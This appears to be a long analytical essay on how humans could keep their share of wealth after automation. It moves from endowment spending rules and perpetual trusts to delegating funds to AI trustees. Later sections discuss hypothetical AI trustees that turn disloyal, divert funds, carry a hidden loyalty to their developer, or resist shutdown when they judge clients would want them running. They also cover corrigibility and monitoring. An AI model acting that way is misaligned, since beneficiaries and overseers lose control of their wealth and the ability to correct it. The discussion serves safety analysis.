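In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the economist James Tobin asked how much a university should spend from its endowment. He called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present" and thought they should treat all generations equally by spending only what the endowment could sustain forever. Students a century later could then enjoy the same activities as today's students. If the fund earns a return r after inflation, the sustainable spending rate is r.

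Norway applies a similar principle to the fund that invests its oil revenue. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

Both rules preserve what the fund can buy. They don't preserve its share of a growing economy. For that, the spending rate must be

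c = r − g

where g is the growth rate of total wealth. With a return of 3 percent and a world economy growing at about 3 percent, Norway would have to spend nothing to keep its share. If it spent the full 3 percent and added no more oil money, the fund's size relative to the world economy would halve about every 23 years. Norwegians may not mind, since they want the money for pensions and hospitals. It would matter a great deal if every human fund followed the same rule and AI owners did not.

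Suppose a fund holds all human wealth, worth 100 units, or 90 percent of the world's total. Both humans and AI owners earn 15 percent a year after inflation, and the AI owners spend 0.5 percent of their wealth. If the fund pays out everything it earns above inflation, it distributes 15 units a year and its real value never changes. Its accounts would show nothing wrong, but the AI owners' wealth grows 14.5 percent a year, so the human share falls to half in about 15 years and to 10 percent in 30. The table compares this with lower spending rates.

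| Spending rule | Spending rate | Payout in the first year | Payout after 30 years | Human share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above inflation | 15% | 15 | 15 | 10% |
| Fixed percentage | 5% | 5 | 100 | 70% |
| Smoothed percentage | about 3.5% | 3.5 | 110 | 79% |
| Fixed percentage | 3% | 3 | 110 | 81% |
| Same rate as the AI owners | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39 | 90% |

After 11 years, the fund that pays 5 percent pays out more each year than the fund that pays 15 percent. People who care only about comfort should therefore also want a lower spending rate, if they can wait a decade. In the bottom row, comfort and share conflict, because matching the AI owners leaves people with less to spend for a generation.

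Norway's rule would become ambiguous at such returns. Today "3 percent" and "the expected real return" describe the same policy. If returns rose to 15 percent, a government that kept spending 3 percent would be in the fourth row, and one that spent the expected real return would be in the first. A fund that wants to hold its share should decide which reading applies before returns rise, because voters would otherwise have a good legal argument for spending five times as much.

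Equal treatment of generations doesn't require a flat payout either. Tobin's trustees don't discount the future, and in the earlier savings formula, someone with a discount rate of zero and γ = 2 spends half the return, or 7.5 percent here. They give up some spending now because each unit they reinvest provides much more later. A flat payout follows only if γ is infinite, which means that no gain to a later, richer generation could justify even the smallest sacrifice by the present one. When returns were a few percent, the difference between these views of fairness was small.

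#### Smoothed payouts and legal minimums

A fund that pays out a fixed percentage of its value must cut its payout by a third when markets fall by a third. Many universities smooth the payout to avoid this. Under Yale's rule, this year's spending is roughly 80 percent of last year's, adjusted for inflation, plus 20 percent of what a target rate would give on the endowment's value. Smoothing also holds spending down when a fund grows quickly, because most of the payout is based on earlier years, when the fund was smaller. With a 5 percent target and a 15 percent return, the fund ends up spending only about 3.5 percent of its current wealth. The same lag is dangerous in a long decline, because the fund keeps basing its payout on wealth it no longer has.

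American law also sets a minimum, requiring most private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Trammell and Patel note that foundations can avoid much of this requirement, commonly by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that has no minimum payout of its own. They add that the minimum would be close to meaningless in an automated economy, where returns would probably be many times higher than 5 percent.

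That is true if the aim is to stop foundations from growing, but not if it is to keep pace with AI owners who spend 0.5 percent. A spending gap of 4.5 points takes the human share from 90 to 50 percent in 49 years, whatever the return. Unless the law made AI owners spend too, a rule meant to keep human foundations from hoarding would hold back some of the few human owners patient enough to compete.

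### What happened to funds built to last

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, tested compound interest by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen at 5 percent interest. After a century, each city was to spend most of the money on public works and let the rest grow for another hundred years. Franklin expected each fund to hold about £4 million by the end, or $18 million at the old exchange rate. Boston ended with almost $5 million and Philadelphia with more than $2 million. Suitable borrowers became scarce, some borrowers never repaid, and the money often earned less than 5 percent.

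Boston's £1,000 was worth about $4,400, so the fund grew roughly 1,100-fold in 200 years, while American output in dollars grew about 30,000-fold. Even if Boston had skipped the payout after the first century, the fund would probably have reached only about $20 million and lost around 85 percent of its size relative to the economy. Franklin's plan succeeded as a gift to the two cities, which remarkably both honoured it for two centuries, but it failed to preserve the fund's share of the economy.

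The London merchant Peter Thellusson tried something similar for his family. When he died in 1797, he left about £600,000 for trustees to invest, with all income to be reinvested until every son, grandson and great-grandson then living had died. The prospect of such a fortune alarmed Parliament, which passed a law in 1800 limiting how long future trusts could accumulate income. At 5 percent, the money would have grown to more than £10 million by the time the last of these descendants died in 1856. But decades of lawsuits and poor management left the heirs little more than the original sum. This is equivalent to trustees diverting almost 5 percent of the fund a year.

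Large family fortunes tend to shrink even without a lawsuit. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu report in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that only 34 names from the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014. That exaggerates the decline, because a family can drop off the list and remain very rich. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames through English probate records from 1858 and found that wealth persisted much more strongly, with a correlation of around 0.7 between generations. If that figure applies to the logarithm of wealth, a family with 100 times the average would have about 25 times the average after one generation, 10 times after two and 5 times after three.

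The lost wealth mostly went to other people, as it did with the British peers. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, periodic splurging will become the only limit on family fortunes. They therefore expect rich families to use more trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly.

#### Norway and Alaska under pressure

Norway's fund grew from about 600 billion kroner at the end of 2001 to nearly 20,000 billion at the end of 2024, through oil revenue, investment returns and a weaker krone. Governments exceeded the 3 percent guideline in 2020, during the pandemic, but have usually stayed below it. They have had little need to break the rule, because the fund's thirtyfold growth has let them spend far more while following it. Withdrawals now exceed a tenth of the mainland economy's output. Norway has shown that a democracy can keep to a fixed percentage for decades, but not that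 voters would accept spending that grows more slowly than wealth, as they would have to if humanity is to keep its share against patient AI owners.

Alaska's fund has stronger legal protection but is more politically contested. A constitutional amendment of 1976 protects the principal, but legislators can spend the earnings by simple majority. Every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982, which gives voters a reason to protect the fund, and in 1999 about 83 percent of them rejected a plan to use some of the earnings for government. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 legislators capped total withdrawals, and the cap is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. They did not settle how to divide the money between dividends and public services,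 so they argue about it every year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, an election year, and $1,000 in 2025.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the Alaskan fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. A $1,000 dividend is less than 1 percent of that per-resident amount. Alaskans have kept their capital intact but lost much of their direct claim on its income. This suggests that a rule against spending the principal protects a share of capital better than it protects a household's living standard, and that a universal fund could disappoint people who had nothing else to live on.

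### Trusts that never have to end

English and American law long prevented families from tying up property forever, though charitable trusts could last indefinitely. Under the rule against perpetuities, a future interest in property is valid only if it is certain to vest, or fail, no later than 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the trust began. A founder could name a newborn grandchild as that person and control the property for perhaps a century. After that, living people had to own it outright and could sell it, give it away or waste it.

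Many US states have since weakened or abolished the rule. South Dakota did so in 1983 and Delaware followed in 1995 for most property other than land, while Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. A federal tax change in 1986 made long trusts much more attractive. It taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted a fixed amount, and money placed in a trust under the exemption could pass between generations untaxed for as long as state law let the trust continue. The exemption is now $15 million per person, which would grow to about $200 billion in a century at a 10 percent return with nothing paid out.

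States compete for this business. In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), the law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. They found that the money moved only to states that didn't tax the income of trusts set up by outsiders, so families wanted low taxes as well as long-lasting control.

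Perpetual trusts make it easier for some humans to save as patiently as an AI owner, because heirs can't reverse the founder's decision to save. But the fortune remains bound by the founder's instructions even when circumstances change, and the people who gain most are already rich. A legislature that permits a 1,000-year trust also can't stop later legislatures from abolishing it. Trammell and Patel mention that one to two centuries ago, most of the Western world abolished the fee tail, an older device that forced land to pass down a family line.

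### Saving now to give later

In work on patient philanthropy that includes *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell studies when someone who wants to do the most good over all time should invest instead of giving. Suppose two donors support the same cause, and one cares less about the future than the other. If the patient donor gives early, the impatient one may give less, since the cause already has money. In the simplest version of the model, the patient donor therefore spends nothing at first, while the impatient one funds the cause. Later, when the impatient donor's money has run out, the patient donor pays for everything from a fund that has grown much larger.

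Whether waiting helps depends on more than the return. Let v be the rate at which a dollar of giving loses value each year, because the recipients get richer or the cheapest opportunities disappear, and let h be the yearly chance of losing the fund to theft, confiscation or a trustee who abandons its purpose. Waiting increases the expected good done at the rate

r − v − h

If the fund returns 5 percent a year, recipients' incomes grow 3 percent and the hazard is 2 percent, a donor gains nothing by waiting. With a return of 15 percent, income growth of 5 percent and the same hazard, waiting gains 8 percent a year, so a gift delayed for 30 years does about 11 times as much good. The case for patience is much stronger if fast growth is coming, provided the fund survives it. If the hazard during the transition to an automated economy were 12 percent a year, the donor should give now.

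If recipients own no capital and their incomes fall to nothing when wages disappear, a dollar becomes more valuable to them over time and v is negative, but only if they are still alive to receive it. A donor who waited 30 years for a better return might have missed the time when they needed it most. There is a case for giving them capital early, because they can then earn the high returns themselves.

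A foundation that follows Trammell's advice also helps preserve the human share while it waits to spend, as long as humans still endorse its purpose. But a large enough payout at the end would undo the effect of decades of saving.

### More people sharing the same fund

A fund that only keeps its real value pays each person less as the population grows. If the population grows 1 percent a year and the total payout stays flat, the payout per person halves in about 70 years. To keep it constant, the fund must spend only r − n of its value each year, where r is the real return and n is population growth, and reinvest the rest of the return.

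Franklin's Boston fund grew about twice as much as American output per person, but it shrank relative to total output because the population grew more than sixtyfold. The number of people sharing a family trust can grow even when the country's population is stable. If each descendant has two children with someone from outside the family, the number of beneficiaries doubles every generation, growing about 2.3 percent a year, so after five generations 32 people share what one person had.

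Family size would also affect who owns what. Trammell and Patel expect a child's eventual wealth in an automated economy to depend on the parents' wealth per child and the fraction they pass on, because education and talent would no longer earn anything. But they think families with the highest birthrates could end up with the largest share of wealth if governments capped inequality.

Individual accounts need another rule for people born later. Suppose every child receives $1,000 at birth and returns are 15 percent a year. By the time the first children turn 18, their accounts hold about $12,400 each, but a baby born that day still gets $1,000. Without wages, the younger child could never catch up by working. A sovereign fund avoids this because a newborn citizen has the same claim as everyone else. Individual accounts could do the same if each newborn received the value of an average account.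 If births each year equaled 1 percent of the population, this would take 1 percent of all account wealth annually. The human share wouldn't fall, because the money would only move between humans. If accounts returned to a common pool when their owners died, and deaths roughly matched births, the pool could cover most or all of the cost.

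## Handing the holdings to an AI trustee

Sovereign funds, family trusts and individual accounts all need someone to choose the investments and turn down requests for a larger payout. If people delegate both jobs to an AI trustee, they keep part of their wealth to live on, and the trustee saves and invests the rest as patiently as any rival investor.

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith explains how this could work even when no human worker can compete with a machine. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the parent supplies the purpose and the guard supplies the labour. AI systems could likewise do all the earning and pass the proceeds to people, who would use them for whatever they valued. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic in many ways, but it shows that human purposes might stay competitive even when human labour no longer is.

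### Copying what a rival would do

The case for delegation rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano set out in 2019. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources have a matching strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one with goals its makers didn't intend. The name comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes use the strategy that would have won for the other.

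Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money, land and computing hardware are flexible, unlike a warehouse full of paperclips. Humans need flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips already knows its goal, but until it starts making them, it needs the same factories, power stations and chips as everyone else. A trustee can therefore make the same investments as that AI and keep the profits for the humans it represents.

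Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. If humans divide into 99 groups of the AI's size, and each group gains influence as well as the AI does, all 100 players can expect the same result. Humans then end up with 99 percent. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, n players divide a prize of fixed size:

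s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1, with every sᵢ ≥ 0

Here sᵢ is player i's share, which depends on what everybody does and on a fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric, so players who swap moves also swap shares. Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is. The coalition forms k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and each group picks its moves at random with the same probabilities as the opposition. By symmetry, the opposition and these k − 1 groups all expect equal shares, so the opposition can expect at most 1/k.

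Copying the AI's bets in the same proportions would appeal to human investors because they wouldn't have to know which technologies or minerals will matter.

The guarantee weakens as the majority shrinks. Humans with 90 percent of the wealth can expect 90 percent, but humans with just under two thirds can count on only half. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games they can't do better than half. A minority has no guarantee at all. In one of Taylor's games, each player names a number, and those who name the most popular one split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which everyone else then has to guess. Humans who plan to rely on copying should therefore start while they still own most of the wealth.

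A real economy is also less symmetric than these games. The best move depends on a player's circumstances, as Taylor notes, so a group without a good site for a power station can't copy a rival that has one. It would have to copy the rival's method of turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor isn't sure how to define that. The proof also requires the coalition to know the opposition's strategy. In reply to a similar worry, Christiano says the trustee would find its own plan by whatever procedure the rival used, rather than watch the rival and imitate it. This removes the need for spying, but only if the trustee plans as well as the rival.

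Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, which Lukas Finnveden grouped in a comment. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, for instance because an AI's progress towards them is easier to check or because people are easier to organise around them. The prize isn't fixed, so a rival can threaten to destroy part of it. Humans also want things besides influence, above all to stay alive. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes, though, that machines depend on complex infrastructure that may also be fragile. Carlsmith adds that a trustee with decent values might refuse to lie, steal or cause suffering when a rival would not.

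Christiano considers misalignment the most important way this plan could fail. If people can build very capable AIs but can't choose what those AIs want, then giving one your capital advances only whatever goals it happens to have. An unaligned trustee holding most of humanity's wealth would in effect own it from the start, regardless of the trust deed, so humans would lose their share immediately.

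### Whether a deferential trustee falls behind

An aligned trustee could still lose to its rivals if it had to defer to people who make mistakes. Wei Dai's objection, discussed earlier in relation to spending, applies to every decision a trustee makes. Dai sees a basic tension between competing successfully and being corrigible, which means letting people correct the system or shut it down. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to hand every move to another AI that plays directly to win and no longer takes the player's advice about how to do so.

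Christiano replies that the trustee should follow people's preferences on reflection, meaning roughly what they would want if they understood the situation and had thought it through. It could then buy an asset its clients had never heard of, if they would approve once they understood the reasons.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower systems. One of them would learn that a user wants an appointment on Tuesday, but would not look for a very different way to achieve the user's long-term aims. Dai suspected that Christiano assumed an AI would learn narrow wishes when arguing that it would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were components for training. The AI that people deployed would learn from a smarter one, which would know everything an unaligned AI knew about which resources were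 worth having. He conceded that one of his older posts had used the terms as Dai read them.

Other readers were also confused. Abram Demski pointed out that people like the taste of candy and avoid it only for long-term reasons, so an AI serving their short-term preferences might feed them candy. Christiano said he meant preferences about the near future that already take later consequences into account. Dai then distinguished between plans that people can understand and plans they can evaluate only with the help of other AIs. A trustee can't match a superhuman rival if it is limited to plans its clients understand. It might if its plans need only a favourable evaluation, but then its clients are approving plans they don't understand.

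Christiano's reply mostly succeeds for investment. A fund's clients don't have to approve each purchase by an AI trustee, just as they don't with a human manager, and "make this grow as fast as possible over the long run" is nearly as clear an aim as winning at chess. The trustee can also defer to humans to some extent without losing much. If waiting for their approval lowers its return by half a percentage point a year, the odds change as much as if it paid out another half a point. People who spend 4 percent a year, where a trustee would spend 1 percent, lose three points, or six times as much.

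The reply is weaker on control, because there is no clear test, like checkmate in chess, of whether the money is still ours. A trustee could raise the fund's value by moving it into companies whose workings only the trustee understood. Christiano says that people may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so the trustee must aim for what they would consider control on reflection. But the clients' safety then depends on how well the trustee predicts what they would conclude. Dai notes that the trustee would have to learn both how people reflect and whose reflection to follow, and that neither is obviously easy. Christiano agreed that the main way the plan could fail is that the AI isn't trying to do the right thing. He has shown that a deferential trustee need not be slow, but this makes the plan depend even more on alignment.

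The reply also doesn't settle what happens when clients clearly ask for something the trustee considers a mistake, such as a payout four times as large. Their share of the economy shrinks if the trustee obeys, but they have lost control of their money if it refuses. The people who set up the trust need to decide in advance how the trustee should respond.

### What a mandate has to settle

#### Whose values count

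In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes giving every person an aligned AI representative as capable as anyone else's. The representative would invest its client's wealth competitively and warn the client when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. It would also point out the client's mistakes, unless the client asked it not to.

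A commenter asked what such a representative could do for a low-skilled worker whom robots had replaced and who had nothing to bargain with. As a trustee, it could do very little, because many people have no capital for it to preserve. The proposal needs to be combined with something like the universal basic capital schemes.

Kulveit (2025) raises a different objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for far more computing power. Today a person can sometimes outsmart a corporation, because the corporation also relies on human brains. But a corporation loses information whenever its employees have to coordinate, so Kulveit expects companies to gain more than individuals from moving their thinking to machines. A corporation's AIs could also share plans seamlessly, while millions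 of personal AIs would serve clients who want different things. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but wants a state aligned with its citizens as well.

This is more worrying for bargaining than for buying shares, since small and large investors pay the same price per share of an index fund. But the best private investments involve bargaining. A single trustee that pooled the money of millions of people could afford as much computing power as a corporation, and there would be no need to coordinate many separate trustees. However, it would have to choose between its beneficiaries when they disagreed about what the money was for.

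#### Present wishes, reflection or a charter

A trustee that follows people's present wishes is easy to correct, but also easy to attack. Christiano notes that if an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can attack by changing what Paul wants, without harming him. Rivals with superhuman persuasion could do this to a great many people.

A fixed charter resists persuasion but can't adapt. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), the American trusts lawyer Steve Murphy gives two examples. Beryl Buck left a fortune to the needy of one California county. It grew so much after her death that the trustees wanted to help people in other counties too, and the courts had to work out what she would have wanted. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons higher than profit, but it then began to lose money.

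Murphy's remedy is an AI trained on the founder's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, which trustees could consult after the founder's death. This is a simple version of following the wishes the founder would have on reflection. The AI would probably do well on questions like those the founder had answered. But for a trust meant to last through an economic transformation, the important questions would be ones the founder never imagined, and the founder would no longer be there to check the AI's answers.

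None of these approaches seems good enough on its own for the whole mandate. A charter could fix the few things people can state precisely, such as the payout, and leave investment choices to the trustee's judgement of what its clients would approve. The clients could still change the charter to match their present wishes, but only after a long delay, so that a majority who had been persuaded to change it would have time to reconsider.

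#### Payouts and the power to dismiss

The payout in particular should not depend on the trustee's view of what people would want on reflection, because a sufficiently patient trustee could always conclude that people would rather wait, and never pay them anything.

The power to dismiss the trustee raises a similar problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies AI alignment, defines corrigibility more strictly than Christiano does. Under its definition, a corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate them, repairs its shutdown button or reports that it is broken, and ensures that any successor it builds stays correctable. Dai saw that a trustee guided by what its clients would want on reflection could violate this definition. If it believed, rightly or wrongly, that they would want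 it to keep running, it might resist when they tried to turn it off. Christiano accepted that requiring obedience to correction may be a wise safeguard, even where people would not choose it on reflection.

For a trust, this means that an actual instruction from named people should be enough to remove the trustee. But the power to dismiss a trustee can easily become a power to spend the capital. If a simple majority can replace a trustee it finds too stingy with a generous one, the capital has little more protection than the earnings of Alaska's fund. A mandate could separate the two powers by letting people replace the trustee immediately but change the payout rule only slowly. The successor would be bound by the same rule.

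### What trust law allows

No AI system can be a trustee in England today. Lloyd Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), explains that a trustee must be a legal person, so that beneficiaries have someone to hold responsible. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some tasks, including managing assets, but only to other legal persons. Trustees can use AI to keep records, monitor markets and suggest investments, but they remain liable for their decisions. When the act requires them to take proper advice on an investment, an AI's advice doesn't count, because the adviser needs a licence.

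Brown also argues that AI is unsuited to trusteeship because the job takes human judgement. One example is a 1987 case about a company that owned a luxury hotel in Torquay. An heir entitled to 46/80 of the shares asked the trustees to transfer them. The court refused because a controlling stake is worth more than a proportional share of the company's value, so the other beneficiaries would have lost out. The trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead. Brown thinks AI cannot yet make such decisions. This is the weaker part of the argument, since putting a value on control is ordinary financial work, and any AI able to manage humanity's wealth could do it. The point about responsibility would still apply however capable the AI became.

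Other lawyers are more willing to change the rules. According to Brown, Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a human one, with human "protectors" to assist it. Zhaoyi Li argues in a post about company boards on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) that an artificial fiduciary need not meet every theoretical criterion if it can fulfill the role's legal purpose. Li also wants to keep a human in the loop, partly for fear that directors would defer to an AI "superdirector".

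Lawyers can get close to an AI trustee under current law. Most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to be trustees, but Murphy suggests making a limited liability company the trustee. A human would manage the company, and its operating agreement would require that manager to follow the AI's directions. Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but a manager who has to follow the AI's directions is a weak safeguard. Family Wealth Report also warns that human review becomes "a legal fiction" when an AI adjusts a portfolio faster than anyone can check. Murphy describes more cautious versions too, in which the AI only advises a human trustee or shares decisions with one.

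FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (2026) describes a worst-case legal arrangement. In several jurisdictions, a family can set up a permanent trust that excuses the trustee from most liability, gives investment decisions to a director who owes the beneficiaries no duty of loyalty, and is kept secret from the beneficiaries. If the director then lets an AI reallocate the assets and it does so badly, nobody is accountable.

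A trust for "purposes humans endorse" might have no beneficiaries. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the law traditionally required a beneficiary so that somebody with a legal claim would watch the trustee. Trusts for purposes, including recent ones for the upkeep of AI companions, lack such a person and leave trustees with more discretion. Crawford wants stricter duties for these trustees, more oversight, time limits and a cap on how much a trust can hold. Oversight would help a trust meant to preserve humanity's share of wealth, but time limits and caps could make that task impossible. Another way to have someone watch the trustee would be to give every living person an enforceable claim on the trust.

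Consumer agents that can spend money, such as the shopping agents Visa launched, have a much smaller job than a trustee. Their record may show whether an AI can follow a shopping list, but not whether it would stay loyal to a charter for a century.

Making AI systems legal persons would remove the need for a human intermediary. It would also let an AI trustee own wealth in its own name, a step towards becoming an owner itself. Chesterman (2026) suggests that if superintelligent machines arrive, whether they become legal persons may depend less on their sophistication than on whether humanity can preserve its "moral and institutional sovereignty". An AI trustee doesn't need legal personality to invest well, so there is little reason to grant it for this purpose.

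### When delegation beats direct holding

Delegation reduces spending but adds two new losses. Diversion, f, is the fraction of the fund that goes each year on fees, poor management or the trustee's own ends. The hazard of loss, h, is the yearly chance that the trustee stops serving its mandate for good. Let c be the rate at which people would spend if they held the capital themselves, p the rate at which the trustee pays out, and r the return, which is the same in both cases. After t years of direct holding, people have

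W(0) × e^((r − c)t)

A loyal trustee's fund grows at the rate r − p − f, and the chance that the trustee is still loyal after t years is e^(−ht). The expected value of what people still control is therefore

W(0) × e^((r − p − f − h)t)

This is larger than the value under direct holding if

p + f + h < c

If people would spend 4 percent of their holdings a year on their own, and the trustee pays out 1 percent and diverts 0.5 percent, delegation is worthwhile for any hazard below 2.5 percent a year. If the trustee also earned one percentage point more than people could, that limit would rise to 3.5 percent.

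That limit is too generous. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, a trustee has an 8 percent chance of still being loyal after a century. The expected wealth matches direct holding because people have a small chance of a very large fund and a large chance of nothing. Their expected income in any given year is also only a quarter of what direct holding would have given them, because the trustee pays out 1 percent of the wealth and they would have spent 4 percent. Even a trustee certain to stay loyal would take about 55 years to pay out as much per year as people would have been spending under direct holding.

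Delegation looks even worse when measured by the human share of wealth. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and AI owners spend 0.5 percent a year. After a century, humans have 21 percent if they hold their capital directly and 77 percent if their trustee stays loyal. But the trustee has only an 8 percent chance of staying loyal that long, so the expected share under delegation is about 6 percent. A loyal trustee leaves people twelve times as rich as direct holding would, but their share is less than four times as large because no share can exceed 100 percent. The hazard has to be below about 1.3 percent a year for delegation to match direct holding on expected share after a century.

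In these figures, the diverted money is wasted. If AI owners received and reinvested it instead, diverting half a percentage point a year would cut the loyal trustee's 77 percent to 46 percent.

#### One trustee or many

Dividing the money among several trustees makes a total loss less likely. The table gives the chance that at least one trustee is still loyal after a century. In the third column, half of each trustee's hazard comes from causes that would strike all ten at once.

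| Yearly hazard for each trustee | One trustee, or ten that fail together | Ten trustees that share half the hazard | Ten independent trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 8% | 28% | 58% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 5% | 7% |

At a hazard of 2.5 percent, appointing ten independent trustees instead of one raises the chance that at least one is loyal from 8 to 58 percent. If the ten are copies of the same system and all fail together, the chance stays at 8 percent.

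Dividing the holdings among several trustees protects people against losing everything, but keeping most of their share depends on each trustee having a low risk of turning disloyal. Ten trustees with a tenth of the money each have the same total expected wealth as one trustee with all of it. If nine have turned disloyal and invest as patiently as the other AI owners, the tenth holds only around 4 percent of the world's wealth for humans, which is still much better than having no loyal trustee left.

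Real trustees would probably be closer to copies than to independent systems. Greenblatt wants to require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal representative. This competition might well lower the hazard for each trustee. But if all the firms started from the same model, a flaw that survived retraining could affect every trustee at once. The most dangerous such flaw would be a hidden loyalty to the original developer. Two trustees from separate developers, trained on different data, could be safer than ten built on one model. If each trustee has an annual hazard of 1 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one of two fully independent trustees is still loyal after a century, about the same as for ten trustees that share half their hazard.

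## Checking that the trustee serves its beneficiaries

Whether delegation pays depends on how much a trustee diverts each year and how likely it is to turn disloyal. Beneficiaries can't observe either directly. They see a yearly report, which the trustee probably wrote. Economists have studied this situation for half a century, mostly in the case of company managers.

### The principal-agent problem

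A principal hires an agent to make decisions for them. The agent knows things the principal doesn't and does things the principal can't see, which economists call hidden information and hidden action. So a shareholder who gets a bad result can't easily tell whether the manager was lazy, dishonest or unlucky.

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out the cost of delegating to an agent. Someone who runs a company and owns all of it spends a dollar on a grander office only if the office is worth at least a dollar to them. Once they sell 40 percent of the shares, they bear only 60 cents of each dollar spent, so they start buying things worth only 60 cents to them. Jensen and Meckling add up the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour, and the remaining loss. The aim is to keep the total as low as possible,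 which may mean tolerating some loss. Suppose an unmonitored trustee would divert 1 percent of a fund each year, and spending 0.1 percent on monitoring cuts that to 0.2 percent. The total cost falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. Spending another 0.3 percent to stop the remaining diversion would leave the beneficiaries worse off.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) asks how to pay an agent whose effort nobody can see. The principal sees only a result x, which depends on effort a and on luck. If the principal doesn't mind risk and the agent does, the best payment s(x) satisfies

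1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here u′ is what an extra dollar is worth to the agent, f is the probability of the result given the effort, f_a is how much that probability changes when effort rises, and λ and μ are constants. Since u′ falls as pay rises, the agent earns more for results that effort makes more likely. Holmström also shows that pay should depend on any other signal that adds information about effort. For example, a manager who loses 2 percent while the market loses 10 has probably done better work than one who gains 12 percent while the market gains 15.

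#### Which remedies work on an AI trustee

Incentive pay works only if the AI trustee wants money, and a trustee that wants money for its own goals becomes an owner of capital itself once it is paid. Suppose the fund returns 10 percent a year and the trustee's fee is 20 percent of each year's gain, as at many hedge funds. The fund grows 8 percent a year after the fee. If the trustee reinvests its fees at 10 percent, after a century it will own 84 percent of its and the fund's combined wealth without having breached its contract.

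Personal liability has the same weakness. A human trustee who steals can lose their house and go to prison, but courts can't impose either penalty on an AI system. The company that runs the system can pay compensation only up to what it owns, which might be a tiny fraction of a fund that holds a large part of humanity's wealth.

An AI trustee, however, could be much easier to inspect than a human manager. Inspectors could make a thousand copies of it, watch how each one handles a different temptation, and keep a complete record of every instruction the trustee gives, which they can't do with a human. But beneficiaries may not understand what they see. When a trustee knows far more than they do, they can't reliably judge its reasons for a purchase by whether the purchase looks wise to them.

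### Managers who control what others own

Company shareholders already face a version of this problem. Beren argues that managers usually have much more real power than the people who own the company. Managers work on one business full time, while an index fund investor owns small stakes in thousands and has almost no reason to study any of them. Outsiders also struggle to see how a company works internally. In Beren's view, ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses and gives them little say over anything else. AI-run companies would widen this gap in power because they would act faster, coordinate better and work in industries their human owners barely understood, so humans could remain the legal owners long after losing control.

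Pay has done little to close this gap. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated in 1990 that the wealth of American chief executives changed by only $3.25 for each $1,000 change in their shareholders' wealth.

Still, shareholders with almost no control have done well. Someone who never votes gets the same dividend per share as an investor who attends every meeting, because courts, large shareholders and the threat of a takeover protect them both. Beren is right about control but gives less reason to think that profits will stop reaching shareholders. The bigger worry is that an AI-run company might lack some of the protection that human employees provide. A human executive who wants to rob the shareholders usually needs help from accountants and clerks, any of whom might report the theft, while a company run by copies of one AI system may have nobody who would report it.

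### What a small diversion costs

If a trustee diverts a fraction f of the fund every year, then after t years the beneficiaries have (1 − f)^t of what an honest trustee would have given them.

| Diverted each year | Left after 30 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 2% |

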